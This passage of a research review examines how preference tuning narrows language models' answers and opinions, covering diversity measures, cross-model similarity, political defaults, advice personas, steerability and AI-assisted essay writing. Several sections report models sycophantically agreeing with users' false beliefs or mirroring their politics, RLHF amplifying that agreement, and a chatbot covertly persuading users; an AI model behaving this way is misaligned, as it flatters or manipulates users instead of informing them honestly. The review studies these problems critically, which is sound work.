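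They also converted the embedding similarities into an effective number of different answers, where sixteen identical answers count as 1 and sixteen unrelated ones count as 16. Averaged over the tasks, this number fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the final assistants. For stories, it fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

Answers with similar embeddings don't always agree. On the contested questions, sentences in different answers from Think still contradicted one another slightly more than they supported one another, according to a classifier. Instruct's answers were slightly more likely to support one another. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions in Think's answers reflected several genuine positions or just inconsistency.

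Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. The base model answered 56 percent of GSM8K problems correctly, and its wrong answers differed from the right ones and from each other. A model that is nearly always right will look less varied even if it knows just as many ways to solve a problem. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety again among correct answers only, and calculated how much of the original drop remained:

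| Task | Share of the drop that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Most of the narrowing on HumanEval therefore came from fewer errors, while most of the narrowing on IFEval was a real loss of alternatives. No such check exists for stories or contested questions, where convergence would matter most to a society. An AI judge preferred the final assistants' stories to the base model's in more than 97 percent of comparisons, so their users get better stories as well as more similar ones.

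Real narrowing among correct answers also weakens a common way to improve accuracy, which is to ask a model the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. With 16 attempts at each GSM8K problem, this raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. Think was already right 93 percent of the time, so it had less to gain, and its repeated attempts were too similar to correct many of its remaining errors.

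Karouzos and colleagues also made Think answer without reasoning, and concluded that this restored no variety because the collapse was built into the model's weights. That holds for most tasks other than summarization. But variety roughly doubled on all three summarization tasks, and on Reddit posts it returned almost to the base model's level. The news summaries also became much worse, so much of the regained variety may have been poor writing.

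### Counting only good answers

Some researchers object to measuring variety without quality, because random text is extremely varied but useless. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure called effective semantic diversity, which counts differences only among answers that meet a quality standard. They applied it to Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, comparing the base models with versions after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

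Their main test used 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each task described the program's input but not what the program should do with it. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors on every test input and always returned something. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on all of those inputs, even if their code differed. This let the researchers measure differences in meaning without using embeddings or an AI judge.

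Preference-tuned models scored higher on this measure than SFT or base models. This can happen even if tuning makes a model's working programs less varied. Suppose a base model writes 100 programs, of which 20 run and all 20 do different things. After tuning, 80 of 100 programs run, but they do only 40 different things. The number of distinct working programs has doubled, although each behaviour now occurs twice on average. In Shypula and colleagues' data, the tuned models' valid programs were likewise less varied, but the models wrote so many more of them that their total score still rose.

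The two studies' findings are closer than their headlines suggest, since Karouzos and colleagues also found less variety among correct answers. Which measure matters depends on the use. Preference tuning helps someone who asks for 100 program ideas and keeps the good ones, because it yields more distinct good ideas in total. Whether users become alike depends more on variety within the good answers. If a thousand people each retry until they get one working program, the chance that two of them get the same one depends on how often each behaviour occurs among working programs. In the invented example, that chance is higher after tuning, even though the model produces more distinct programs in total.

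Shypula and colleagues also reported higher effective diversity for tuned models in creative writing, using 100 story prompts, but this result depends heavily on one AI judge. GPT-4.1-mini rated each story's quality and the similarity of each pair on a scale from 0 to 1. A pair's score was the product of its two quality ratings, multiplied by one minus its similarity. Tuned models can therefore score higher without writing more varied stories. For example, if tuning raised each story's quality from 0.5 to 0.8 and left the similarity at 0.6, the score would rise from 0.10 to about 0.26.

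### Comparison with human variety

None of these before-and-after comparisons shows whether a model's answers vary less than people's, because a model might lose half of its variety and still vary as much as people do. When Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people on programming problems, both Qwen models' programs varied more in structure than accepted human solutions, and both Gemma models' programs varied less.

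On opinion surveys, each model was told which demographic group to answer as, and its probabilities for the listed options were compared with the answers of real people in that group. The three models whose answers were too uniform did worst on the World Values Survey, the only one of the three surveys to cover many countries. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, came close to the human level.

We can't tell whether Qwen's extra variety on programming problems remained from before preference tuning or had some other source without earlier versions of the same models. The comparison with people also depends on the reference group. Accepted solutions to a programming contest exclude failed attempts, and a survey fixes the possible answers in advance.

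### Whether another company's assistant gives different answers

A narrow model would matter less if people used many assistants that were narrow in different ways. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested this on more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The requests came from real chatbot conversations and included hypothetical questions and requests for slogans and product descriptions.

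When a model answered the same request repeatedly, the average embedding similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o come from different companies and countries, but their answers had a similarity of 0.81, and their descriptions of an iPhone case shared several phrases. Two Qwen models from Alibaba wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

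These numbers should be judged against the similarity one would expect between answers to the same request. Jiang and colleagues gave a reference figure of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, which any sensible pair of answers to the same request would exceed. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison, using pairs from the original data that answered the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves more than their shared topic requires, since their answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different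 ideas, but this excess is far smaller than the original comparison implied.

The benefit of switching assistants depends on which two a person uses. Pairs of models with a similarity of around 0.71, the lower end of the cross-model range, give answers that differ about as much as answers with different ideas. Pairs at 0.81 or 0.82 give answers about as similar as repeated answers from a single model, so switching between them would add little. For the same reason, Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may not produce real variety.

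Jiang and colleagues reported that when models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers formed two main groups, one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found one dominant idea and many rare alternatives. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of 750 answers, and a weaver in 13.6 percent. Two random answers from this set would both mention a river about 65 percent of the time. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so answers to most requests would probably match less often.

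Nobody knows whether people would give much more varied answers. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, and human volunteers might also choose that comparison often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but discarded the results because they suspected that AI had written most of their online participants' answers.

Similarity between companies' models doesn't show that preference tuning caused it. Jiang and colleagues didn't compare training stages, and they list shared web data, training on other models' output and alignment methods as possible explanations. A base model trained on the same books might also favour the same metaphors, such as time as a river.

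One part of *Artificial Hivemind* does bear on preference tuning. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and checked whether six reward models gave similar ratings. The agreement was weaker among answers that people considered about equally good. The researchers argue that reward models give such answers different scores, so training favours one of them for no good reason. This fits the theoretical point that small accidental gaps in reward can remove variety. The evidence is only suggestive, however, because correlations are usually weaker among items that barely differ in quality.

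Changing the request can help, and it takes less work than changing the assistant. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that asked the model to avoid the metaphor most language models would choose. Among answers that an AI labeller could classify, the two most effective rewordings reduced the share that used the most common idea from 48 percent to about 35 percent. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the researchers didn't check whether the new metaphors were any good.

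## Which opinions tuned models express, and whether they mirror the user

A tuned model that gives everyone the same default answer about politics or a personal problem would draw people with different views towards one position, while a sycophantic model, which agrees with the view each user has shown, would leave them as far apart as they were. Current models do some of both, and the balance depends partly on how much a request reveals about the person asking.

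### Default answers on political questions

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief, describes early research in which Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers with public-opinion surveys. The models they tested are long out of date, and newer tests often use tasks closer to what people ask AI assistants to do.

Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 political issues. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the roughly 148,000 texts favoured no single party and usually fell near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT's texts were mostly neutral and balanced. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, differed markedly from the other models on migration,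 crime and gender. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) also reported large differences between companies' chatbots, with clear partisan slants in some.

A model's political position can be near the middle because its texts are balanced, because its opinions are moderate, or because its strong opinions on separate issues cancel out. These would affect readers differently. A balanced text leaves readers room to keep their own view, while a model with strong opinions could move its users left on one issue and right on another, making them more alike on both.

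In a March 2026 *Financial Times* analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch argued that chatbots make politics less polarized. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), he tested popular chatbots with tens of thousands of survey answers on policy and social beliefs from the Cooperative Election Study. All the chatbots steered conversations away from extreme positions and towards moderate ones that experts tend to hold. Grok steered towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left.

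The analysis measured chatbots' answers and did not observe anyone changing their mind. James Rosen-Birch, a critic writing in UnHerd (2026), explains that the "users" were language models, half of which had instructions on what to believe. Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion by weighting the opening position at 80 percent and the chatbot's answer at 20 percent.

That formula largely determines the result. Suppose a user's opinion lies some distance from a chatbot's usual position, and the chatbot's answer to that user lies k times as far from that position in the same direction. If the chatbot ignores the user's views, k is 0, and if it repeats them exactly, k is 1. The weighted average puts the user at 0.8 + 0.2k times the original distance, which is closer to the chatbot's usual position whenever k is below 1. The analysis shows that chatbots give committed partisans answers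 less extreme than their own views, but the size of the effect on users is an assumption.

Rosen-Birch argues that the assumption is unjustified, because the study behind it tested models instructed to persuade people. The weight may well be too high for ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) found that a chatbot covertly arguing against users' views shifted those views by only 0.034 standard deviations. Rosen-Birch's objection that the analysis ignores sycophancy is less convincing, because Burn-Murdoch reports that the pull away from the extremes remained, on average, when the chatbots knew a user's leanings.

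### A reassuring manner in personal advice

Models also have a default way of giving advice. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, took 1,280 situations that people had described on Reddit and compared human replies chosen by the community with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. An AI judge sorted the replies into five "personas":

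- A Healer comforts people and supports their own realistic judgment.
- A Stoic challenges them and also supports their judgment.
- A Technician gives neutral, practical help.
- An Enabler comforts them but bypasses their judgment or accepts unsupported claims.
- A Doomer is harsh and offers no way forward.

Between 91.3 and 99.8 percent of the AI replies used the Healer persona, depending on the model, compared with 46.2 percent of the human replies. The effective number of personas, which would be 5 if an adviser used all of them equally, was 3.87 for people and between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models. Kumar and colleagues call the models' reliance on one persona "persona collapse."

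An assistant can respond to everyone in the same manner while supporting different opinions. For example, two people on opposite sides of a quarrel could each describe it to an assistant, receive the same warm support and become more confident that they were right. A Healer isn't supposed to accept unsupported claims, but it may not recognize them when it hears only one side.

For Olmo 3 Instruct, the share of Healer replies rose from 27 percent in the base model to 70 percent after SFT and 78 percent after DPO, then fell to 74 percent in the final version. Most of the change therefore came from SFT, as did most of the loss of variety in this model family's answers to contested questions. Reassurance increased after training according to all three AI judges that the researchers tried, but the range of personas shrank according to only one.

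Restoring the human range of personas made the advice worse. Kumar and colleagues trained the final Olmo model to imitate human replies. This raised its effective number of personas from 2.3 to at least 4.1, about the human level. But when the human reply was Stoic, 57 to 68 percent of the imitations were Doomer. In a blind test, 178 people experienced in giving advice ranked each imitation model above the original only about a quarter of the time, even when judging which reply would help more in the long run.

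The original model could challenge people constructively but rarely did so unprompted. It produced a suitable challenge in at least one of six attempts for only 8 percent of the situations that called for one. Its success rate roughly tripled when it received guidance on the approach drawn from the human reply.

### Whether users can override the default

A narrow default matters less if users can easily get a different answer by asking for one. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training can weaken this ability, which they call steerability. Their multiple-choice questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable options, each reflecting one end of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one end of each of six values, then tested the copies on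 new questions, including some about work and family, two subjects left out of the training.

At first, the models readily answered from either end when told to. During SFT, they soon chose the favoured end on nearly all neutral questions, which the researchers call default collapse. They also became less steerable, meaning they were worse at taking the other side on request. RLHF and DPO had both effects too, and a weaker KL penalty made the models even less steerable. The ability to argue for the other side in free text lasted longer, but it also declined with further training.

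A model might fail to follow such an instruction because it refuses, or because it can no longer identify which answer fits the requested view. The researchers tested this by asking it to match answers to views, and found that most failures came from an inability to identify the right answer. They then took copies of Llama 3.1 that had lost nearly all steerability and gave them a little extra training on the matching task. Matching and steerability both recovered to over 90 percent on new questions, while the models largely kept their default views. Some of the recovery may have come from the similar wording of the two tasks, but the experiment suggests that developers could give a model a firm default without making it hard to override.

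Dierking and colleagues deliberately used training data that favoured one side. Developers train commercial assistants with many aims and on data from many sources, so the experiment shows how steerability can disappear but doesn't measure how much of it those assistants have lost.

### How preference data reward agreement

Preference tuning can also make a model agree with its users more often. A rater may choose an agreeable answer because it seems kinder, or because the rater shares the user's belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such choices make the tuned model more sycophantic. They considered requests that reveal a false belief, and divided the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, their result amounts to

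odds of agreeing after tuning = odds of agreeing before tuning × M(agree) / M(correct)

where M is the average of exp(r / β) over the starting model's answers of that type. Suppose the model agrees with a mistake 20 percent of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.2 points higher than every correction. At β = 0.1, tuning raises the rate of agreement to 65 percent. If corrections score 0.2 points higher instead, the rate falls to 3 percent. A model that almost never agreed with the mistake beforehand has little agreement to amplify.

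A reward model that favours agreement can give high scores to opposite answers, such as one that backs a car ban when the user supports it and one that rejects the ban when the user opposes it. This can happen even when the training data covers both sides of a dispute equally.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken suggestion or an objection to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, larger samples produced more agreement on those prompts and less on the others. A model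 trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than its SFT version.

The reward models therefore scored correction above agreement on most prompts, but these questions had right answers. On contested political questions, rewarding accuracy does less to favour disagreement, so agreement might score higher more often. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that tuning produces more sycophancy when people rate answers to their own requests than when independent raters judge those answers.

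### How far models follow their users

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They call it "ideological mimicry" when a model shifts its stated position towards the politics signalled by a request. The table shows how far apart a model's answers were, on a five-point scale, when requests signalled opposite politics.

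| Signal | Difference in the model's position |
|---|---|
| Loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants" | 0.74 on average |
| Political assumptions built into the question | 1.14 on average |
| A description of the user as liberal or conservative | 0.61 to 1.48, depending on the model |

Changing only the loaded terms reversed the side a model took in 16.9 percent of paired questions for open-weight models and 4.2 percent for closed ones. Among the closed models, the rate on multiple-choice questions was 20.9 percent for GPT-6 Luna but below 1 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A user's race, gender, age and education had much less effect than their stated ideology.

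The figure for built-in assumptions may partly reflect models' tendency to agree with any statement. In the multiple-choice version, models rated their agreement with statements from opposite sides, so a model that agreed with everything would seem to have changed its position. That can't be the whole explanation, because the effect was larger in free-text answers for eight of the ten models.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues didn't identify which training stage caused the mimicry. Sensitivity to loaded terms could already exist in a base model, because people who write "illegal immigrants" often go on to argue for tighter controls, and a base model learns to continue text in the same way.

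Models also agree with some users more readily than others. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) had simulated users debate Qwen and Llama models for five turns. When the users chose positions that matched their politics, the models accepted left-wing users' arguments 48 percent of the time in the first turn and 82 percent in the fifth. For radical right users, acceptance rose from 9 to 19 percent.

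This gap partly reflects the models' preference for progressive positions, but it remained when users with different politics defended the same position. By the last turn, the models accepted 37 percent of arguments for conservative positions when left-wing users made them, and 11 percent when radical right users did. If people followed such a model, left-wing users would mostly stay where they were while right-wing users moved left. The average opinion would shift, and the two groups would become more alike.

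The researchers largely removed this asymmetry without using preference comparisons. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on Wikipedia articles and another on the corresponding articles from Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia. After adjustment for other differences, the Wikipedia copy was 13 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-wing user than from a right-wing one. For the Grokipedia copy, the difference was 1 point in the opposite direction.

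*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people and a chatbot each changed their positions during a debate. The study assigned each of 266 people one of 50 everyday controversies, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. Some debated the issue for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which was instructed to oppose their view, while a control group read a statement of the opposing case. GPT-4o moved 1.20 points towards the user on a five-point scale, or 1.46 points when it was personalized with the user's profile and earlier opinions. People's ratings changed by 0.12 points more than the control group's after debating the standard chatbot, and by 0.18 points more after debating the personalized one. Neither difference was statistically significant.

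GPT-4o may have moved back to its usual position rather than adapting to users. The researchers had assigned it an extreme starting position, and on average it moved towards neutral without crossing to the user's side. The figures for human participants count changes in either direction, so they don't show whether the participants' opinions became more alike.

### Neutral questions, stated views and stored memory

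If a question reveals nothing about the user, the model has nothing to mirror (k is 0 in the earlier notation) and should give its default opinion. Everyone then gets an answer from the same narrow range, and anyone who accepts it moves toward that range. But real questions are rarely as neutral as survey items, and a single loaded term can change a model's position, so many users will get some mirroring without having stated a view.

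When users state their views, the result depends on whether the model's answers vary as much as those views do. In the earlier example, where a group moves halfway towards the assistant's answers, the standard deviation fell from 2 to 1 when everyone got the same answer (k = 0) and stayed at 2 when the model fully mirrored each user (k = 1). It falls to 1.5 if k is 0.5 and rises to 2.2 if k is 1.2. Partial mirroring therefore slows convergence but doesn't prevent it, and users move further apart only if the model exaggerates their views.

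Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found gaps of 0.61 to 1.48 points between answers to liberals and conservatives, which could put k below or above 1. If the two groups of users were 2 points apart on an issue, k would be between about 0.3 and 0.7, and the models would still bring them closer together. If they were only 1 point apart, k would be between about 0.6 and 1.5, and the models with the largest gaps would move them further apart. Mirroring is therefore most likely to increase disagreement on issues where users disagree only mildly.

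Preference tuning can raise or lower k. Training on one-sided comparisons lowers it by making a model harder to steer, while training on comparisons that reward agreement raises it. Personalizing a model by training it on each user's preferences could raise k further.

Stored memory should also make mirroring more likely, because an assistant can apply a view the user stated once to later questions, including neutral ones. The evidence is indirect, because Macmillan-Scott and colleagues supplied a written biography in a single exchange, which is a rough substitute for memories gathered over months. GPT-4o moved further when it had a user's profile, but the difference of about 0.26 points could be chance. Burn-Murdoch's results suggest that a chatbot that knows a hardliner's politics still usually gives a more moderate answer than that person would. If so, memory would weaken the pull towards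 the default but not eliminate it.

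## Experiments on essays and opinion pieces written with AI

People who write essays with an AI model tend to produce more similar texts than people who write alone. Almost all the evidence that preference tuning is responsible comes from a single 2023 experiment, and the two models it compared also differed in other ways.

### A tuned model and a base model

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 American writers to write short argumentative essays on ten questions from a *New York Times* series for students, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, in random order and on different topics. The study collected 100 essays per condition, ten on each topic. When writers pressed a key, the model offered five possible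 continuations of their text. Writers were told to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay, but they could reject all of them.

Heavier use of the tuned model can't explain the results, because the writers used the two models about equally. They accepted suggestions about 70 percent of the time with both, and GPT-3 wrote 36 percent of the characters in the finished essays, compared with 32 percent for InstructGPT.

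To compare the essays' content, Padmakumar and He had another model summarize each essay as a list of key points. They measured how similar each essay was to the others on its topic, using both the summaries and the full texts. One measure, Rouge-L, is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, and the other uses embeddings. Higher scores mean more similar essays, except in the last row.

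| Measure | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wording, key points | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
| Shared wording, full essays | 0.1498 | 0.1523 | 0.1621 |
| Embedding similarity, key points | 0.6305 | 0.6284 | 0.6437 |
| Embedding similarity, full essays | 0.6044 | 0.6130 | 0.6318 |
| Distinct phrases as a share of all five-word phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

The essays written with InstructGPT were the most alike on every measure. On the first measure, they scored 8 percent higher than essays written without AI and 5 percent higher than essays written with GPT-3. The difference between essays written with GPT-3 and those written without AI was not statistically significant.

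The significance tests somewhat overstate the evidence because they assume that the essays' scores are independent, even though every comparison between two essays counts towards both scores. But a separate test, which repeatedly reshuffled the essays between conditions, also found fewer distinct key points with InstructGPT than in either of the other conditions.

The effect is small partly because people wrote most of the text. If a model writes a third of each of two essays, a random passage from each will both come from the model only about one time in nine. People who let a model write nearly everything could produce essays that are much more alike than these writers' essays were.

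Padmakumar and He recorded every keystroke, so they could separate people's own text from the model's. The five-word phrases that people typed themselves followed a similar pattern in all three conditions, and their own key points were no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3. The extra similarity came from InstructGPT's text. Its five suggestions at a given moment also resembled each other more than GPT-3's did, with an average similarity score of 0.20 against 0.11.

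This result would be expected if preference tuning narrows a model's answers, but the experiment measured the combined effect of everything OpenAI changed between the GPT-3 and InstructGPT models, not just that of preference tuning. The GPT-3 model was davinci, OpenAI's original base model from 2020. The InstructGPT model was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in late 2022 and built on a later base model trained on much more computer code. It had also gone through SFT, which removed more variety than DPO did in both Olmo 3 assistants.

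Some of the similarity may also come from InstructGPT being better at keeping to the topic. The most repeated phrases in the essays written with InstructGPT often echoed the question, as in "selfish to pursue risky sports", while those in the essays people wrote alone were more often generic, such as "but on the other hand". A model that keeps to the topic will reuse the question's wording even if the opinions it expresses are varied. This could explain some of the repeated phrases, but it explains the smaller number of distinct key points less convincingly.

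Researchers could now separate the effects of the training stages by giving writers versions of an open model, such as Olmo 3, from successive stages. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, or repeated the original comparison with current models. Newer studies vary other factors. The writing experiment in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) compares writers who have no AI, one general assistant or two specialized ones. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes Padmakumar and He's experiment as its direct antecedent and lists essay structure and prompt wording among the gaps in earlier research.

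### How suggestions enter people's own writing

A model can also influence the sentences that people write themselves. To find out how, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (*Reactive Writers*, 2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written a short piece on whether social media is good for society. The participants had written with an assistant that used a GPT-3 model, which the researchers had instructed to favour one side. The assistant inserted a suggestion at the cursor whenever the writer paused for a second or two. The researchers replayed each session and asked what the writer had been thinking at particular moments.

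Writers described responding to the model's suggestions in three steps. A suggestion first interrupted them while they were still working out what to say. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one said. "I'm reading the sentence." They then decided whether they agreed with it, and many accepted a suggestion as long as it didn't contradict their view. Finally, they changed some words or added a personal experience, but usually kept the suggestion's main idea. Bhat and colleagues call this "reactive writing", because people respond to the model's ideas instead of starting from their own.

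Most of the writers felt in control throughout, since they could reject or change anything. But they could only choose among the ideas the assistant offered. One writer said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the suggestions.

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment. People in that experiment had an assistant whose suggestions favored social media, one whose suggestions opposed it, or no assistant. Those with an assistant took about 31 percent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner, which fits the interviewees' accounts of stopping to read and judge suggestions. Seeing at least one suggestion about a topic, such as loneliness or addiction, nearly quadrupled the odds that the topic appeared in a person's essay. It also raised the odds that the person wrote about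 the topic in their own words, by a factor of 1.65.

These ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence, because someone who has already begun to write about addiction will get more suggestions about addiction. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is not strictly causal. The comparison between the two assistants is more reliable, because the original experiment assigned people to one or the other. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people with the positive assistant wrote more about connections with friends and people around the world. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote without AI.

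Padmakumar and He may have found no such effect on people's own text because they compared people's own key points only between the two AI conditions. If both models had steered their users' thinking equally, this comparison would not have shown it. They did compare people's phrases with those of people writing alone, but writers can adopt an idea without using its wording. The tools also differed. Padmakumar and He's writers asked for suggestions and chose among five, while those in the later study received one at a time, without asking, from a deliberately slanted model. An ordinary assistant would presumably influence its users less than the slanted one did.

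A suggestion can also give people the same topic without giving them the same opinion. Two of the interviewees disagreed with a suggestion so strongly that they wrote a rebuttal. If a million people received that suggestion, many more would write about its subject, but some would argue against it. Embedding scores mix topic with opinion, so they would still show convergence.

### Letting the model write most of the essay

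Chatbots let people hand over much more of the work than sentence-completion tools do. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 people to have access to GPT-4o mini, to use as they wished, and the other 45 to write without AI.

Of the 55 participants who could use the model, 28 had it generate less than 40 percent of their text, and 12 of these refused to let it write any. The other 27 relied on it more heavily. Participants reported their own usage, and the researchers checked these reports against the chat logs. An AI judge classified each essay as answering yes, answering no or remaining neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among the heavy users than among people without AI.

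That figure is a relative increase, so its effect on disagreement depends on how many essays were neutral to begin with. Suppose 30 percent of the essays written without AI were neutral and the rest were evenly split between yes and no. About 51 percent of the heavy users' essays would then be neutral. If yes counts as 1, neutral as 0 and no as −1, the standard deviation would fall from 0.84 to 0.70. The essays' positions would be closer together, but their average would still be 0.

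However, Abdulhai and colleagues randomly assigned only access to the model, and participants with access chose how much to use it. People with no strong view about money and happiness may have been more willing to let a model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. If the light users were exactly as neutral as the people without AI, the increase for the whole group would be about 34 percent, half the headline figure.

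The embeddings of heavy users' essays were also more alike, forming a tight cluster apart from the essays written without AI. Light users' essays were spread out much like those written without AI. This fits the arithmetic above, in which similarity rises steeply with the model's share of the text, but the same self-selection problem applies. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without AI did. But the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays, so dissatisfaction may do little to discourage heavy use.

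A neutral essay is only weak evidence that its writer holds neutral views. The study measured the positions expressed in texts, and separate experiments would be needed to test whether the writers' attitudes changed. It also used only one tuned model, so it can't show whether preference tuning made that model neutral. The essays were plausibly neutral because current models often treat political questions in a balanced way, whichever training stage produced that tendency.

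### Asking a model to revise a finished draft

Abdulhai and colleagues avoided the problem of choice in a second test by removing the user. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had received comments from an expert and written a second draft. The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku with various instructions, with and without the expert's comments, and compared the results with the students' own revisions.

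The students changed their essays slightly and in many different directions. All three models made larger changes, which moved the essays in much the same direction on a plot of their embeddings. When asked for a general revision, the models used 40 to 60 percent fewer pronouns and 57 to 90 percent more adjectives, replacing personal stories with a more formal style. The models also changed some conclusions. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. In Claude's version, America was not ready until it could introduce them efficiently and enjoy their advantages.

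Essays could all move the same distance in the same direction without becoming more alike. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the revised essays were also less diverse, but the distances they give measure how far essays moved, not how far apart they ended up. There is therefore stronger evidence that models push essays in a shared direction than that models make essays more alike.

The instruction also matters more than the paper's summary suggests. The prompt for "minimal edits" actually told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which invites large changes. When the prompt asked only for better grammar, the changes were much smaller:

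| Average movement of the essays, without expert comments | "Minimal" rewrite | Grammar only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.347 | 0.039 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.240 | 0.051 |

Someone who asks for corrections can therefore keep most of a draft's meaning, but a conclusion may still occasionally change, as in the example about America's readiness, which came from a grammar edit. A rewrite will bring the text much closer to what the model usually writes.

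### Suggestions with an American default

A shared default affects people differently depending on how far they start from it. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) studied this with 60 Indian and 58 American participants. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half of each group, chosen at random, received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

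The suggestions often reflected Western preferences. The most common food suggestions included pizza and sushi, and the festival suggestions favoured Christmas. Indian participants still relied on the suggestions more than Americans did, with about 53 percent of the text in their essays coming from the model, compared with 42 percent for Americans. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that non-native English speakers may find such help more appealing.

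Agarwal and colleagues found that Indian participants wrote more like Americans when they had the AI suggestions. Some of the change was in content, such as which foods they named, but they also described their own food and festivals as a Western outsider might. Essays became more alike within each country too.

Each suggestion also helped Indians less. With AI, Indians finished 35 percent faster and Americans 30 percent faster, but Indians had to accept more suggestions to do so and edited them in slightly more of their texts. People whose culture differs from a model's default may therefore have to choose between doing extra work and accepting text that suits them less well.

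In the researchers' preliminary tests, the model produced Indian suggestions once the text gave it an Indian context, much as models adapt to a user's politics. This suggests that the pull towards the default is strongest at the start of a text, before the writer has given any context. The experiment may understate that pull, because Indians who take online surveys for Western researchers probably know American culture better than most Indians do.

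Agarwal and colleagues tested only the finished GPT-4o, so the American default could have come from the base model's training text or from later training.

### What writers prefer and what readers see

People might notice and correct AI writing that changes what they seem to think. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. For each of three political proposals, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph giving their opinion. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then used one of these three answers to write a paragraph on the participant's behalf. Participants edited the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and said which version they would rather use.

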